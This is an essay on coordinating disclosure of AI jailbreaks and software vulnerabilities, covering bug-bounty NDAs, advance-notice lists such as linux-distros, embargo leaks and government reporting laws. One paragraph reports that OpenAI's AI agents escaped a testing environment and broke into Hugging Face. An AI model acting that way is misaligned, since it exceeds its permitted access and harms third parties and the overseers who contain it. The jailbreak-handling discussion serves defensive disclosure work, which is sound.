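Companies set different terms when they are the ones reporting. Anthropic aims to publish details of serious flaws it finds in other people's software after 30 days, and of other flaws after 45 days, unless it sees a compelling security reason to wait. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, promises in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* to give developers advance notice of the most serious weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks, but keeps its freedom to publish. It wrote the policy to be consistent with AEF-1, a standard that requires independent evaluators to publish and follow such a policy.

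Strict NDAs may also deter the researchers whom bounties are meant to attract. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite her, along with Hacker News commenters who objected to the terms of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty. One commenter was very interested in the subject but thought an NDA was a lot to ask. Forum comments are weak evidence of how many skilled researchers stay away. Those who do stay away can still post their findings on social media, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that many choose to.

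### The case for NDAs

The main advantage of NDAs, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave concede, is that they deter researchers from publishing before the fix, which may give attackers a working method. An embargo alone relies on people wanting to be included in the next one. That works for Linux distributors, which deal with each other every month. It works much less well for a stranger who has found one spectacular jailbreak and would become famous by posting it, and a contract gives that person a reason to wait.

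Confidentiality also lets a developer show outsiders things it would otherwise keep to itself. Participants in Anthropic's 2025 round attacked filters that had not yet been released, when a discovery could still change the product. Few companies would give that access to people who were free to describe the filters publicly right away.

The best argument for secrecy without an end date is that the harmful answers are still harmful after a fix, and the old prompt may work on another company's model or, with a little rewording, on the same one. That is a good reason to keep the prompts and answers secret for a very long time. It doesn't justify hiding that the jailbreak existed, how serious it was or how long the developer took to block it, or keeping the method from another developer whose model is exposed.

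Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore want narrower NDAs. These would cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period, and would make exceptions for telling governments and other affected developers. This would keep most of the contracts' benefits. A developer might still object that a general description would help skilled attackers work out where to look. That is sometimes true, but a coordinator could review the text first.

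### Legal protection for the reporter

A researcher who signs nothing avoids the NDA but may have no legal protection for tests that break a developer's usage policy. Companies that run bug bounties usually offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or report people who follow the rules. Anthropic's security policy contains one for good-faith research, but Anthropic alone decides what qualifies. The same policy puts jailbreaks out of scope, so it is unclear whether the safe harbour protects someone who emails one to the address the policy provides.

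Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten US state bills on frontier AI and found that none had a safe harbour for AI-assisted security research. The bills put duties on developers, so the risk to researchers is indirect. A Michigan bill, for example, would require large developers to plan for AI-assisted cyberattacks. A developer trying to comply might well block or report a customer whose legitimate testing looks like an attack.

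Researchers can lower the risk by testing as little as possible, keeping only the dangerous output they need, and never making a report conditional on payment. Under Anthropic's policy, anyone who makes threats loses the safe harbour, and a message that mentions publication and money in the same paragraph can easily read as a threat.

### Sharing between developers

If developers reliably warned each other, it would matter less which of them a researcher told first. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the Frontier Model Forum has brokered an agreement that lets its member firms, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, exchange jailbreak data and ways of blocking attacks. How much they use it is not public, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for figures. *FLARE-AI* found little evidence of such sharing between competitors, though members may be exchanging more than outsiders can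 see. So an outside researcher can't assume that telling one member will alert the rest, and a developer that doesn't belong to the Forum isn't entitled to the information.

Competition is one reason to keep a report private, because a company gains little by helping a rival fix its product. Liability is another. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting its models' risks because "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". A developer could avoid acknowledging a report for the same reason. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill, SB 3444, that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm, and later retreated from that position. The testimony shows that OpenAI worries about liability, but not that it has ever ignored a report for that reason.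 Ignoring a report is also a poor legal strategy if the sender kept a dated copy.

Antitrust law worries companies too, since it restricts what competitors may agree among themselves. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust problems. They were addressing ordinary cybersecurity, but sharing a prompt and an example of a filter that blocks it seems similar enough. A joint decision by four competitors to withdraw a product or delay a release would be harder to defend, so an embargo agreement should leave each developer to make its own product decisions.

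### When employees talk to an outside evaluator

Outsiders get some of the most useful information about a model's weaknesses from the developer's own staff, whose contracts restrict them more tightly than the terms of any bounty would. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how badly this can go when the two sides disagree about what staff may share.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published its report in late August. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety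 organization.

The three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, deny mishandling anything. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He said that "talking to METR" was his job and that the company gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers say he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, they also warn that the company's communications about the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement about safety.

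OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also sent staff an internal memo on the matter, Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

Neither side has made public what was shared, so outsiders can't say who is right. A company can invite an evaluator in and still have legitimate secrets to protect from it, such as customer data or the details of an unreleased model. But employees who talk to that evaluator as part of their job need to know the limits beforehand. For an embargo, the developer should put in writing which employees may speak to the coordinator and the other developers, what they may share, and who can approve an exception quickly. Otherwise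 cautious employees will say nothing, and the coordinator and other developers won't hear from the people who understand the weakness best.

### A clearing house for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose eventually moving most of this work to an independent clearing house. It would take reports all year, check submitters' identities, and grade severity by one standard. It would tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a reasonable fix. Afterwards it would help the researcher publish, pay a bounty from a fund that developers pay into, and release statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long they took to fix.

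Many of the researchers behind FLARE-AI proposed a disclosure coordination centre in 2025, mainly to get a flaw report to everyone the flaw affects. The proposal is more modest than the clearing house because the centre can work with existing severity grades and payments instead of replacing them. FLARE-AI supplies much of what the centre would need, and CERT/CC could do the coordinating.

Security is the most serious objection to either. An organization that receives every unfixed jailbreak is an attractive target for spies and criminals. *FLARE-AI* acknowledges this risk and addresses it by storing nothing centrally, but a clearing house that grades findings would have to hold at least some of them. The clearing house could limit the damage from a breach by deleting prompts once the developers have them and by asking specialists to judge redacted answers.

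The organization's independence would be hard to guarantee, because developers would fund the bounties and help write the grading standard, and could pressure it by threatening to leave. Participation would be voluntary, and the companies that now ignore reports are the least likely to join. Identity checks would deter people who report anonymously because they fear legal trouble. Small developers might lack the staff to handle a stream of machine-readable reports.

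None of these objections seems to rule out coordination, since CERT/CC has operated despite most of them since 1988. But they are a reason to start with just passing reports to four companies, which requires little agreement among them. A common grade and a common fund would require much more.

### Routing the worked case

The four developers in the worked case, which is invented, differ in how they take reports. Developer A runs a private bounty with a permanent NDA. Developer B accepts jailbreak reports from anyone. Developer C excludes jailbreaks from its programme and lists only a general safety address, and Developer D has no programme.

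The researcher signs nothing until all four developers know. On the first day, the researcher uses FLARE-AI to prepare a report, removes the public databases from the list of recipients, and sends it to the four developers and CERT/CC. The report gives the model, version and means of access, the test dates, the success rate on that developer's model and the specialist's opinion of the redacted excerpts. It leaves out the prompt and all weapons-related answers. The researcher discloses that other developers' models have the same weakness, without naming them, and that nothing has been published. Few forms include a question about publication, although the people who sort reports told the FLARE-AI team that they badly need to know. The researcher also asks for a named contact and a secure way to send the method.

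B replies the same afternoon, and D the next morning. A offers the researcher a place in its bounty program, with a large reward, if they sign the NDA first. The researcher asks for the NDA to have an end date and exceptions that allow disclosure to the other developers, the coordinator and governments. A's lawyers need a month to consider this, so the researcher gives up the reward, and A's safety team agrees to take the report without a contract.

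C sends only an automated reply. After three working days CERT/CC, which has contacts at C from earlier software cases, finds an engineer who can receive the method. Each developer gets the prompt only after confirming who will open it, and CERT/CC records the names. By the end of the first week all four developers have it, and none of them can stop the researcher from talking to the others.

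## Choosing who is told early, and governing the list

At the end of the first week of the worked case, four developers and CERT/CC know the method. Companies that run D's model for paying customers also have good reason to want it, because they could put a filter in front of the model. So do outside evaluators, who could check whether the developers' fixes work. Each new recipient may protect more people but also adds another way for the method to leak. Software projects have faced this choice for years and still disagree. One Linux group gives selected organizations up to 14 days' notice of a flaw, while another gives no notice to anyone.

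### How linux-distros works

The best-documented advance-notice list is linux-distros, a private mailing list for the security teams of Linux distributions, which package Linux and other software into complete operating systems. A sister list, distros, also includes makers of other Unix-like systems. Openwall publishes the rules, including who qualifies, in *Operating system distribution security contact lists*.

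A distribution must have users outside its own organization and a public record, going back at least a year, of releasing security fixes within ten days of a problem becoming public. Openwall requires this speed because the list often gives only about a week's notice, which does little for the users of a distribution that is slow to release fixes. A distribution that rebuilds another one's packages has to explain how early notice would help, since it would normally wait for the original to release a fix. At least one of the applicant's people must also be vouched for by a current member, or by an outsider with years of activity on oss-security, the public mailing list where embargoed problems eventually appear.

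Applicants make their case on oss-security, where anyone can object. The list's administrator, known as Solar Designer, admitted the distribution AlmaLinux in December 2023 after such a discussion (Solar Designer, 2023, *AlmaLinux Distros List Application*). Two months earlier, someone from one of China's largest cloud providers had asked to join. Solar Designer pointed them to the published criteria, which have no nationality requirement (Solar Designer, 2023, *How can I join the linux-distros mailing list and become a representative?*).

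Members have to contribute work as well as receive warnings. Qualys, a security company that has reported kernel flaws to the list, found that members reviewed and tested the patches thoroughly.

The list subscribes named individuals, each with their own encryption key. A reporter encrypts a message to the list's key, and the server encrypts it again for each subscriber. Subject lines stay readable, so Openwall advises reporters to keep sensitive details out of them. Solar Designer (2012) reported in *(linux-distros) membership changes* that 18 distributions had 38 subscribers, seven of them at Red Hat, and that Red Hat and SUSE had recently taken some people off the list. Such removals matter because anyone who stays subscribed after changing jobs still receives every embargoed report.

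A member may share a report only with colleagues who need it to fix the problem for users or, in rare cases, to protect the distribution's own essential infrastructure. Those colleagues must first agree to the same terms. The member may not tell the rest of the company or its customers, hint at the problem, or release a fix without explaining it. Companies can be tempted to release fixes early. In October 2026, the software company Chainguard released fixes for two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, before the embargo ended, according to Barnes (2026) in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*.

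Under the published rules, a member responsible for a leak must immediately tell the reporter and the list, investigate how far the information went, and explain how it will prevent another leak. The rules set no fixed penalty. This probably gets more leaks reported than automatic expulsion would, since a member that expects expulsion has a reason to keep quiet.

### Marking how far a message may travel

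Membership rules determine who receives a message. To specify what recipients may do with it, many security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of four labels standardized by FIRST. The current version dates from August 2022.

| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the named recipients |
| TLP:AMBER | People in the recipient's organization and its clients who need to know |
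| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

Under a stricter form of amber, TLP:AMBER+STRICT, recipients may not share the information with their clients. The sender may add further limits. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* requires recipients to get the sender's explicit permission before sharing more widely.

The labels mainly prevent honest mistakes, such as an engineer assuming that a warning is meant for customers too. They do not encrypt messages or stop anyone from forwarding them. Openwall classes linux-distros messages as TLP:AMBER, but its extra limits make them more restricted than AMBER+STRICT, since most people at a member's own company may not see them.

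A single label is too coarse for a jailbreak report. The prompt could be TLP:RED, the description of what it does TLP:AMBER+STRICT, and the fact that a developer is working on a problem TLP:GREEN. A safety engineer could then ask a manager for more staff without sending them a working jailbreak.

### Meltdown, Spectre and the hardware process

Some flaws take too long to fix for the linux-distros list to handle from the start. In *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again*, Solar Designer (2023) wrote that embargoes on processor flaws last 3 to 12 months or more, and suggested bringing these flaws to the list only when the publication date was final and close. The finder of Zenbleed, a processor flaw, did roughly this in July 2023. List members got only two days' notice, over a weekend, but still appreciated it.

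Meltdown and Spectre are the best-known case of a long hardware embargo going wrong. They were flaws in how processors run instructions ahead of time, and they let a malicious program read memory it should not have been able to see. Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, began reporting them to Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017. The companies planned to disclose the flaws on January 9, 2018.

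By then the largest operating system makers and cloud companies had been preparing for months. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Intel had also told some big customers, including Lenovo and Alibaba, before it told the US government. The volunteers behind OpenBSD, a free operating system known for its security, heard nothing, and those behind FreeBSD heard only in late December. Many smaller cloud providers learned of the flaws from the news, although their customers, who shared processors with strangers, were among the people most at risk.

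The secret got out through public work on the repair. Linux developers work in public, and in late 2017 they were rushing through a large change to how the kernel, the core of the system, separates its memory from that of other programs. The change slowed computers down, and outsiders wondered why anyone would accept that. An AMD engineer then explained in a public patch that AMD's chips did not need the change, and described the kind of attack it guarded against. The Register, a technology news site, published the story on January 2. Google published the details the next day, six days ahead of schedule, citing press reports and growing speculation. Leaving out OpenBSD and the small cloud providers therefore hadn't kept the secret, and they had to start their repairs after it was public.

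The Linux kernel documentation's *Embargoed hardware issues* now describes a process for flaws of this kind. A small team of security officers receives the report, sets up an encrypted mailing list for that incident, and picks the developers who know the affected part of the kernel. The reporter supplies a list of everyone else who already knows or should know, so that developers at different companies can find each other. If the developers need another expert, they can add one unless the reporter objects within five working days.

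The kernel team isn't a formal body and can't sign an NDA, so participants pledge secrecy instead. Anyone who breaks the pledge loses access to the current incident and all future ones. The documentation calls this a "highly effective deterrent in our community", which is plausible for people whose professional standing depends on kernel work. Participants also may not work on shared resources, such as an employer's build servers, where colleagues might notice.

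Only people who help build the fix learn of the flaw early. Distributions that only want time to prepare get no warning, and everyone receives the fix at the same time. Kees Cook stated this explicitly in *Documentation*, a 2023 change to the text, because people had repeatedly mistaken the process for an advance-notice list.

### Why the kernel team warns nobody

The team that handles software flaws in the Linux kernel also refuses to warn anyone early. A flaw called Copy Fail, which let any ordinary user of a Linux machine take full control of the machine, tested that policy in 2026. Researchers reported it to the kernel team on March 23, developers committed a fix on April 1, and the researchers went public on April 29 (UCLA, 2026). A working exploit was online within a day of the announcement.

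The fix had been public for four weeks, but many distributions use older kernel versions and have to adapt each fix to them. They hadn't adapted this one because they had no indication that it mattered more than others. Solar Designer (2026), in *CVE-2026-31431*, counted 168 kernel flaws that received severity scores on the same day as Copy Fail. Their scores ranged from 7.1 to 9.8 out of 10, and Copy Fail got 7.8. Solar Designer asked the kernel team to warn linux-distros about a week before any such flaw became public.

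Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's senior developers, refused on May 1. In *CVE-2026-31431*, Kroah-Hartman (2026) wrote that the team was not allowed to notify anyone ahead of time, "otherwise we will have to tell everyone about everything", and that this was the only policy acceptable to "all the legal/governmental agencies". The message names no agency or law, so outsiders can't tell whether the same constraint would apply to another project. Kroah-Hartman also denied knowing that publication was imminent, explaining that nobody has to tell the team before releasing an exploit. In a later message, *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail*, Kroah-Hartman (2026) argued that this flaw had stood out only after the fact, because the finders published exploit code.

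One person on the list criticized the refusal, calling the process opaque and seemingly hostile. "Hostile to whom?" Kroah-Hartman replied, asking whether that meant distributions that don't follow the stable kernel releases. In a Mastodon discussion headed *So CopyFail CVE-2026-31431 is a thing*, a member of the security team at Debian, a volunteer-maintained distribution, would have liked a warning and help adapting the fix, but conceded that it is hard to decide whom to include. Another participant, zmanion, proposed giving distributions a week's warning and argued that a leak would be "no worse than not notifying distros".

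That is true only if the leak is public, because everyone then learns of the flaw at once and the distributions can at least start work. If a member quietly passes the details to an attacker, the attacker has up to a week before other people know there is anything to fix. Kroah-Hartman seems to have had this in mind when he wrote on Mastodon that all early-disclosure lists are leaks, since governments would otherwise not let them exist. Nobody in the thread offered evidence that this is true of linux-distros.

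Kroah-Hartman's other argument is harder to answer. Open-source software runs everywhere, so why should distributions hear about a flaw before a hospital or a power company does? The usual reply is that almost everyone gets the kernel from a distribution. Vegard Nossum of Oracle made this point in 2023, and Kosina (2023) quotes and supports it in *Handling of embargoed security issues*. By that argument, distributions deserve no special favour, but they hear first because somebody has to adapt the fix before the hospital can install it.

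A week's notice would have helped some distributions more than others. Debian's volunteers issued their security advisory on April 30, less than nine hours after the kernel developers tagged a suitable release, so a warning would have saved them about a day. Other distributions had advisories but no updates when the exploit was already circulating. Attacks were under way by April 30, so saving even one day would have been useful.

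The kernel team's policy doesn't stop a reporter from warning distributions. Openwall's rules allow it once the kernel team has a fix, and on the forum Hacker News bonzini described getting the kernel team's agreement to take a flaw to the list that March. But the two groups' rules differ so much that Qualys decided in 2026 to deal only with the kernel team, even though it had found the list clearly beneficial. The groups had also disagreed about exploits in 2023, when Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, objected to a list rule that anyone who shared a proof of concept had to publish it later. The list now lets reporters withhold exploits that are not an essential part of the description. A list for jailbreaks would need that exception from the start, or reporters who showed members the prompt would have to publish it later.

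### Microsoft's programme and the SharePoint attacks

Microsoft runs a larger and more commercial list, the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), which gives security companies early details of flaws in Microsoft's products so that those companies' products can block attacks. Red Hot Cyber (2025) reported that the program had about 100 partners, a dozen of them Chinese, and gave up to five days' notice.

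In July 2025, attackers broke into organizations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. Cyber Security News reported more than 400 compromised systems. Microsoft investigated whether a MAPP member had leaked the details, and the dates made that a reasonable question:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | A researcher demonstrates the flaw at a hacking contest |
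| June 24 | First notice to MAPP members |
| July 3 | Second notice |
| July 7 | Third notice; first known attacks |
| July 8 | Microsoft releases a patch, which attackers then get around |

Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* cites Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro for the dates of the notices. The dates of the first attacks and the patch come from ProPublica. The attacks began before the patch was released, so the attackers can't have worked out the flaw by studying the patch. But they may have found it on their own, or heard about it from someone who knew of the contest entry. The June notice came two weeks before the patch, so at least some members seem to have had much more than five days.

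That same month, Microsoft limited access for companies in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", including China (Bloomberg Tax, *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws*, 2025). Those companies used to get proof-of-concept code before the patch. Microsoft now sends them "a more general written description" (quoted in Windows Central) at the same time as the patch. Paganini (2025), in *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*, describes the aim as reducing leaks while keeping the programme useful to defenders.

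The press reports describe an inquiry and do not establish that anyone leaked. Microsoft had reason to make the change even if nobody did, because a company legally required to tell its government about vulnerabilities can't keep an embargo even if it wants to. The limits mean that customers of the affected companies now get protection later than other companies' customers. After a proven breach in 2012, by contrast, Microsoft expelled Hangzhou DPtech for leaking proof-of-concept code in violation of its NDA and left the other Chinese members in.

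### OpenAI's five-stage plan

AI developers now run embargoes on other people's software too, because their models find so many flaws. In October 2026, after two months of work on the PHP flaws, OpenAI proposed a general process in OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, sets out the five stages:

1. The maintainers, the researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix. They also have AI models attack the fix and look for related flaws.
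2. Organizations that need time to prepare get a head start. For example, a hosting company might test a temporary defence, and a security company might write rules that block the attack.
3. The responders bring in governments.
4. Once the plans for the fix and for publication are firm, the maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the release, the responders publish guidance and help people install the patch.

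Who is told early depends on how much an organization protects others, how long it needs to act, and whether it can handle sensitive information. OpenAI wants the same criteria applied to comparable organizations, and the maintainers make the final decision. Recipients get only the information their job requires, which may be signs of an attack to look for in network logs or, for a few, a working exploit.

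Giving maintainers the final say makes sense for PHP. They know the code and who depends on it, and they have less reason than OpenAI or a security company to favour particular customers. But volunteer maintainers may not have time to judge dozens of requests for access, and OpenAI expects far more such findings in the coming months. The company has asked for advice on how to weigh wide early notice against the risk of a leak.

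If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, the plan doesn't say who should decide. PHP has one group of maintainers, whereas a weakness shared by four AI developers would involve four rival groups.

### The arithmetic of a leak

A simple formula shows how the risk grows with the number of recipients. Suppose each recipient has the same small chance, p, of leaking on any given day. The chance that one recipient keeps the secret for one day is 1 − p. With n recipients over T days, there are nT chances to leak, so the probability of at least one leak is:

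1 − (1 − p)^(nT)

The illustrative figures below use an invented p of 0.05%, or one leak per 2,000 recipient-days on average. A recipient-day is one recipient knowing the secret for one day.

| Who knows, and for how long | Recipient-days | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 100 recipients for 60 days | 6,000 | 95% |
| 10 recipients for 60 days | 600 | 26% |
| 10 recipients for 53 days, then 100 for the last 7 | 1,230 | 46% |

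If most recipients need only a week to prepare, telling them at the start instead of in the last week roughly doubles the chance of a leak, from 46% to 95%, and gains them nothing. Even late notice adds considerable risk, because the final week in the third row accounts for more recipient-days (700) than the previous 53 days combined (530). Shortening the late notice to two days would lower the chance of a leak to 32%.

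The formula assumes that leaks are independent, but they can have shared causes, which make them cluster. Recipients may use the same email provider or AI coding tool, and a single breach there would expose them all. They also hold the same secret, and some secrets are easier to let slip or more valuable to steal. For a given average p, clustering makes at least one leak less likely than the formula predicts. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.01% or 0.09% for everyone, depending on the secret. The average is still 0.05%, but the chance of a leak with 100 recipients over 60 days drops from 95% to 72%.

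One careless company can be a greater risk than twenty careful ones, so removing it may help more than shortening the list elsewhere. The chance of a leak also probably rises near the end of the embargo, when engineers are testing fixes and writers are preparing announcements. The 2012 figures from linux-distros suggest that n should count the people and systems with access.

Microsoft's programme gives a rough check on the invented rate. With 100 partners and five days' notice, a p of 0.05% would produce a leak in 22% of cases. Microsoft releases patches every month, so there would be two or three leaks a year, but press accounts describe one established leak, in 2012. Either vetted companies under contract leak much less often, or most leaks go unnoticed. The SharePoint inquiry makes the second explanation hard to rule out.

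The formula also leaves out the chance that someone else will discover the same flaw, which no membership rule can prevent. Calif, a security company working with OpenAI, used an OpenAI model to find one of the two PHP flaws, and another security company, Wiz, independently found both.

### Draft rules for AI developers

An advance-notice list for jailbreaks and other AI weaknesses could take most of its rules from these examples. The draft below assumes a coordinator such as CERT/CC runs the list.

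1. Every applicant states what it would do with the information before publication. If it can't name an action that would protect someone, it waits for the public notice. Openwall asks reporters to apply much the same test before they post to linux-distros.
2. The coordinator decides who joins, after consulting the person who reported the weakness. An affected developer may object to a recipient within one working day, in writing and only on security grounds.
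3. Access goes to named people, each with their own encryption key, and the coordinator removes anyone who changes jobs. The prompt is TLP:RED, and a developer may not add readers without asking.
4. Recipients may use the information only to protect users. They may not use it to compare products, win customers or train a model to attack others.
5. A recipient that leaks must report it at once. An honest and prompt report counts in its favour. The coordinator excludes the people responsible before it considers excluding their company.
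6. The criteria and the standing members are public. After each embargo, the coordinator publishes which organizations knew and from what date, unless naming one would reveal a weakness that remains open.

The fifth rule is gentler than the kernel's hardware process because nobody else can fix an excluded AI company's model, so its users stay exposed. When a kernel developer loses standing for breaking the pledge, another expert can take over the work.

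A public membership list shows spies whom to target. Linux-distros publishes its list despite this risk, and the large AI developers are obvious targets anyway. Keeping a list secret would make it harder to notice if the coordinator had filled it with friends.

Different kinds of recipient also need different information at different times.

| Recipient | Condition for joining | What it receives | When |
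|---|---|---|---|
| Rival developer | The weakness affects its model, or probably does | The method and its own test results | At the same time as the other developers |
| Foreign developer | The same, plus a statement of any legal duty to pass the information on | The same, or a general description if it has such a duty | With the others, or when their fixes are in place |
| Open-weight developer | It can train a safer release or warn companies that use its model | The method and its own test results | At the same time as the other developers |
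| Cloud host | It runs an affected model for other people and can filter requests | A filter and harmless test requests | In the last week |
| Evaluator | A developer or the coordinator needs a particular test | What that test requires | When the test is ready to run |

Rival developers should be told at the same time, because whoever hears first gains a competitive advantage. A company that knew its rivals were still vulnerable could time its own announcement to embarrass them. Withholding from each developer how often the attack works on the others' models reduces that temptation. It also keeps developers from learning which defences work for the others, so the coordinator should let them share filters voluntarily.

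Foreign developers are the most contested group. Microsoft's approach of looking at whether a company has a legal duty to report findings to a government is better than a ban by nationality, because such a duty would break the embargo and a company can show that it has none. The approach also applies to US developers. If one must report a finding to Washington, the other members should know that too.

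How much the restriction achieves depends on the weakness. A government that receives an unpatched SharePoint exploit can use it against thousands of targets the same day. A government that receives a jailbreak for weapons advice gains much less, since a state that wants such a weapon can hire chemists. The greater risk is that the jailbreak leaks to people who can't hire them. But if the foreign developer's model has the same weakness and nobody tells the developer, anyone with access to that model can keep using the method. So the case for sharing the full method abroad is stronger for weapons jailbreaks than for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

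Open-weight developers pass the first rule because they can improve the next release and warn companies, even though they can't repair the copies that people already have. But they need one extra condition, which follows from Meltdown. They often publish their training data or safety tests along with the model, and new examples showing how to refuse a particular method would reveal the method, so they should leave those examples out of what they publish.

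Cloud hosts, like Linux distributions, stand between the developer and the users and can protect many people with one change. Most of them don't need the attack prompt. A filter that recognizes the method, with harmless requests to test it, would be less dangerous if it leaked, although a skilled attacker might work out the method from the filter.

Evaluators have the weakest claim to early notice, because they neither build the model nor run it. They are useful when a developer wants a fix tested independently. Some sell testing services or maintain collections of attacks, so the coordinator should ask them to agree not to add the method to either until the embargo ends.

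### Applying the rules to the worked case

In the hypothetical worked case, no single company can act as the maintainer, so CERT/CC decides who joins, in consultation with the researcher. It asks each developer for the names of the people who need the prompt. Developer A sends eleven names. CERT/CC accepts the three who will build and test the filter, and the other eight get a description without the prompt. Developers B, C and D also settle on three people each. With two people at CERT/CC and the researcher, 15 people hold the full method.

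A then objects to D's place on the list because of the downloaded copies. CERT/CC rejects the objection because only D knows which companies to warn. D has contacts at 40 of them. Six run the model on their own servers for customers, and the other 34 use it through those six, so a filter at the six would protect the customers of all 40.

One of the six hosts is in a country whose law would require it to report the weakness to the government. CERT/CC gives the other five a filter a week before publication, and gives that host the filter and a general description on the day of publication. That host's customers go without protection for a week longer. The delay matters less than it would for a closed model, because an attacker who wants to use D's model can already run a copy at home.

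Including two people at each of the five hosts for seven days adds 70 recipient-days. Including two people at all 40 companies would have added 80 recipient-days every day, and 34 of those companies could only have waited for their host.

An independent evaluator also asks to join, hoping to study how jailbreaks spread between models. CERT/CC says no because the research, though worthwhile, protects nobody before publication. A few days later, B asks the same evaluator to test its new filter. CERT/CC admits two testers for that job, gives them the prompt under TLP:RED, and adds their names to the record.

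## Telling governments, and reporting capabilities that no patch removes

At the start of the second week of the worked case, nobody has told a government. A government may be able to protect people whom the developers can't, such as the potential victims of someone running a downloaded copy of D's model. But it can also order a company to withdraw a product, or keep the weakness for its own use. The question of whether to tell a government is hardest to avoid with a dangerous capability, because there may be nothing to patch and many of the remaining defences need a government to organize them.

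### What a government can do with a report

A government that learns of a weakness can defend against it, for example by warning power companies or replacing the encryption on its own networks. It can also write new rules for developers or halt a product, and its intelligence agencies can use the weakness against other countries. One agency may have several of these jobs. The US National Security Agency (NSA) protects the government's classified networks and also breaks other countries' codes.

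The US government uses a procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose the flaws it finds or keep them secret. Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that this process favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. Citing two anonymous sources, Bloomberg reported in 2014 that the NSA had known about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in encryption software, for at least two years and had used it. The NSA denied this, and outsiders can't verify either account.

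Exclusion from the next embargo is a weak threat against a government, which can demand the next report by law or get it from another recipient. The sender can control only what goes into the report, so choosing what to include matters more than any promise of secrecy.

### Laws that compel early reporting

Some companies have no choice about telling a government. The three laws below differ most in what triggers a report.

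| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties in force since September 11, 2026 | Makers of digital products sold in the EU | A vulnerability that attackers are already exploiting, or a severe security incident | Early warning in 24 hours and a fuller notice in 72; for a vulnerability, a final report within 14 days of a fix | A national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
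| China's rules on vulnerabilities in network products, in force since September 2021 | Makers of network products | Any vulnerability they learn of in their product | Two days | The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of the most advanced AI models | A "critical safety incident", such as a death caused by loss of control of a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority |

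The Chinese rules also bar anyone from giving unpublished details of a flaw to a foreign organization other than the product's maker. A researcher in China who found a flaw in an American product could therefore report it to the American company but not to CERT/CC, which makes it hard for the researcher to join a multi-party embargo. After an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company found Log4Shell in 2021 and reported it to the software's maintainers, the ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well.

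Lawmakers didn't write any of these rules with jailbreaks in mind. A jailbreak that only a researcher has used doesn't meet the EU's test of active exploitation, and a chatbot that runs entirely on its developer's servers may not count as a product under the same EU act. In California, a reported jailbreak would not normally count as a critical safety incident unless harm followed. It is unclear whether the Chinese rules cover jailbreaks, so a careful company there might report one.

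The main objection to such laws is that they create a store of unfixed flaws that spies and criminals would want to steal. More than fifty security experts made this argument in an October 2023 open letter about a draft of the EU act, and they also feared that governments would use the reports for surveillance. Governments have lost such secrets before. In 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, and criminals soon used one of them in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted British hospitals.

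In China, the worry is that the state is the attacker. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reported in 2023 that organizations working with China's main civilian intelligence agency receive data from the ministry's database. In 2022, Microsoft suggested that the reporting rule had probably contributed to Chinese state hackers' growing use of previously unknown flaws. This evidence is circumstantial, since hackers can find flaws without the database.

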